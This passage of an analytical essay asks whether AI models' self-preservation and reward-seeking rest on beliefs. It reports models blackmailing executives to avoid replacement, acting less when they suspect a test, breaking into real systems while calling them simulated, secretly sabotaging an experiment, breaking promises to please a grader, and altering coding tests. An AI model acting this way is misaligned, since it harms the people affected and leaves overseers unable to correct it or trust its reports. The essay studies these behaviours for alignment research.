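If a system tries to survive only to achieve its goals, it should resist replacement much less when its replacement will pursue the same goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested sixteen models in a fictional company that was about to replace them. Each model could try to prevent this by blackmailing the executive responsible. In one version, the researchers gave the model a goal that its replacement would not share. In another, they gave it no goal, and the company's emails said that the replacement had exactly the same priorities.

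| Model | Blackmail: different goals | Blackmail: same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved as expected of systems that valued survival only as a means. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed much less, but the emails may not have changed their beliefs. In some runs, models wrote that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement. In others, they immediately reasoned that self-preservation was critical. A model that distrusts the reassurance still holds the belief that supports the subgoal, whereas a model that values survival for its own sake doesn't need that belief to try to preserve itself.

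Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs, so something else about a run may have influenced both the statement and the action. Even if the belief made the difference, this could have been because a test involves no real replacement to prevent, or because a model that suspects a test may think that someone is checking its conduct.

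The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is very small, but it provides no evidence that suspecting a test made the model behave better.

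### Acknowledging the evidence and going ahead

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised only about 1 per cent as real.

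The investigators then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added clearer signs that it was on the real internet. In about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, the model now acknowledged that the target might be real. But it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Adding a line that stated outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

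If a belief is information that guides what a system does, then what Mythos 5 wrote about the target was poor evidence of what it believed. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. Alternatively, the model may have believed the target might be real but given too little weight to the harm it might cause, and clearer evidence about the target wouldn't fix that.

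The model's pursuit of its task also seems to have affected its beliefs. Sometimes it admitted a small chance of real harm, and the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it then claimed that the environment was certainly simulated, though the question had given it no evidence for this. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. A belief of this kind may therefore not stay corrected while the system pursues the same task.

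Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission. In replays, further evidence that the company was real lowered the rate at which it engaged the company's system only from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. So changing a belief can work well, but only if the subgoal depends on that belief.

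When investigators gave an unreleased research model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never tried to engage its targets, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. It had dropped one subgoal and kept the goal that produced it. In another replay, the investigators let the model give up the goal itself by telling it that it could abandon the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

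### Instilled beliefs about the grader

Evidence in a prompt may make a model suspect it is being tested, so some researchers change its beliefs through further training. One method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that beliefs instilled this way persist under hostile questioning and affect how a model handles related tasks.

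Højmark and colleagues used the method to study whether models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

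| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model shows that changing a belief can largely remove an unwanted subgoal. If the model was breaking the promise to get a high score, it had little reason to do so once it believed honesty would score better. But similar documents had a much smaller effect on the early version, so the belief about the grader alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The most likely explanation is that training had made the model more inclined to pursue the grader's approval.

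Results on coding style support this. At four stages of the same training run, Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about trivial matters, such as who prefers single quotation marks and who prefers double. When the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, later versions of the model sided more with the grader on average. The stage of training made much less difference when the other three disagreed among themselves, so the later versions weren't just more easily influenced by invented documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

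Højmark and colleagues always set two authorities against each other because beliefs are hard to change one at a time. In early trials, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted the style. A developer who trains a model to believe that a subgoal is useless might likewise change its other beliefs unintentionally.

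They also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing coding tests, and which had learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter tests.

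A radical cognitivist could say that training had changed another belief, so that the late version of o3 now predicted it would do whatever the grader rewards. The experiment doesn't exclude this. Højmark and colleagues deliberately described what the authorities wanted rather than how models behave, because a model might have imitated any behaviour described in the documents. But whether we call the late version's tendency a belief or an end, the new information about the grader did not remove it. If the model learned that the grader rewards completion after all, it would probably start breaking promises again, just as the agent in the worked example returned to avoiding shutdown.

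The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the models didn't always recall the instilled beliefs when relevant. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly check whether the fine-tuning had changed anything besides the intended beliefs. These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't easily explain why the effect grew for the grader in particular.

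Ordinary safety training might also change only beliefs. If developers penalise a model that aims to please its grader for lying, it may learn that lying scores badly in similar situations. Højmark and colleagues expect such training to generalise poorly to situations where nobody is checking. The model would then have lost the subgoal in the situations its developers checked, but might still have it in others.

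### Could evidence change the ends themselves?

On Ratoff's theory, an agent's ends depend on what it believes it will do, so suitable evidence should be able to change its ends too. Ratoff applies a similar idea to AI in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021). "Predictive processing" is the family of theories, including Friston's, on which the mind works by reducing prediction errors. Ratoff argues that future general AI will have a mind of this kind and will come to share human moral motivations, whatever motivations it starts with.

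A reply, *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), summarises the reasoning. The human behaviour a predictive system learns from is arguably mostly moral, and gives it no examples of anyone taking over the world. So the system will expect to behave the same way, and will act as it expects.

This requires the system to treat human behaviour as evidence about itself. But a system that knows it is a machine could predict people accurately without expecting to act as they do, and its own past is usually better evidence of how it will act. People also try very hard to stay alive, so a system that learned its ends from them might come to value its survival as an end, which would be worse than valuing it as a means. In active inference, evidence about what usually happens also needn't change the prior that encodes an agent's preferences.

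Something like Ratoff's proposal may still work in practice. Anthropic trained Claude on stories in which AI characters face situations like those in the blackmail tests, choose differently and explain their reasons. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's test for such behaviour. The stories may have changed what the models expect an AI like themselves to do, which is the kind of change Ratoff's theory requires. But the score is also consistent with the stories having changed what the models value, since the characters discuss why blackmail is wrong.

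The improvement may also be limited to similar situations. In the scenario about the experiment, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the work without permission in 5 of 20 runs, although it told the team it had done so. They note that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. Better information might help the first model but not the second, which already recognises the harm.

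### Changing preferences, or changing the facts

Thornley's approach is to change what an agent prefers. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he proves a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions about preference and planning, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects with one. This holds however likely the agent thinks shutdown is, as long as it can make shutdown less likely.

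His proposed solution is to give agents *incomplete* preferences. Such an agent prefers doing its task well to doing it badly when the two runs would last equally long, but has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. In the worked example, acting to avoid shutdown reduces the value of a completed run from 1 to 0.95, and the agent gains only a better chance of a longer run, which it doesn't prefer. So it won't act to avoid shutdown whether it believes the shutdown rate is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and the log of its first five runs gives it no reason to start.

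Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce performance. An agent with no preference for longer runs might have no reason to prevent an accidental power failure. He suggests looking instead at preferences that depend on what the agent is asked to do. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it alone, but drops it when asked. An AI agent might similarly prefer to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop.

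Training an agent to have either kind of preference faces the problem Højmark and colleagues raise. A model might act as if it had the preference only because it believes its grader rewards doing so. Developers would then have changed a belief when they meant to change a preference, and might not notice until the model encountered a situation without a grader.

Developers can also change the facts, so that true beliefs no longer support the subgoal. Suppose they save the agent's work whenever someone shuts it down, so that it loses only a tenth of the task's value. Even at the true shutdown rate of 30 per cent, it expects to lose only 0.03 per run, which is less than the 0.05 it would give up to avoid shutdown. More experience will confirm that avoiding shutdown isn't worthwhile.

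Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar proposal for unintended goals, such as getting a high score. Developers would give the AI what it wants as long as they don't notice it acting dangerously. It would then have less to gain from disempowering them, and they wouldn't need to deceive it. The proposal only works if the goal is easy to satisfy. An agent that always wants more sand counted would still lose something whenever someone switched it off.
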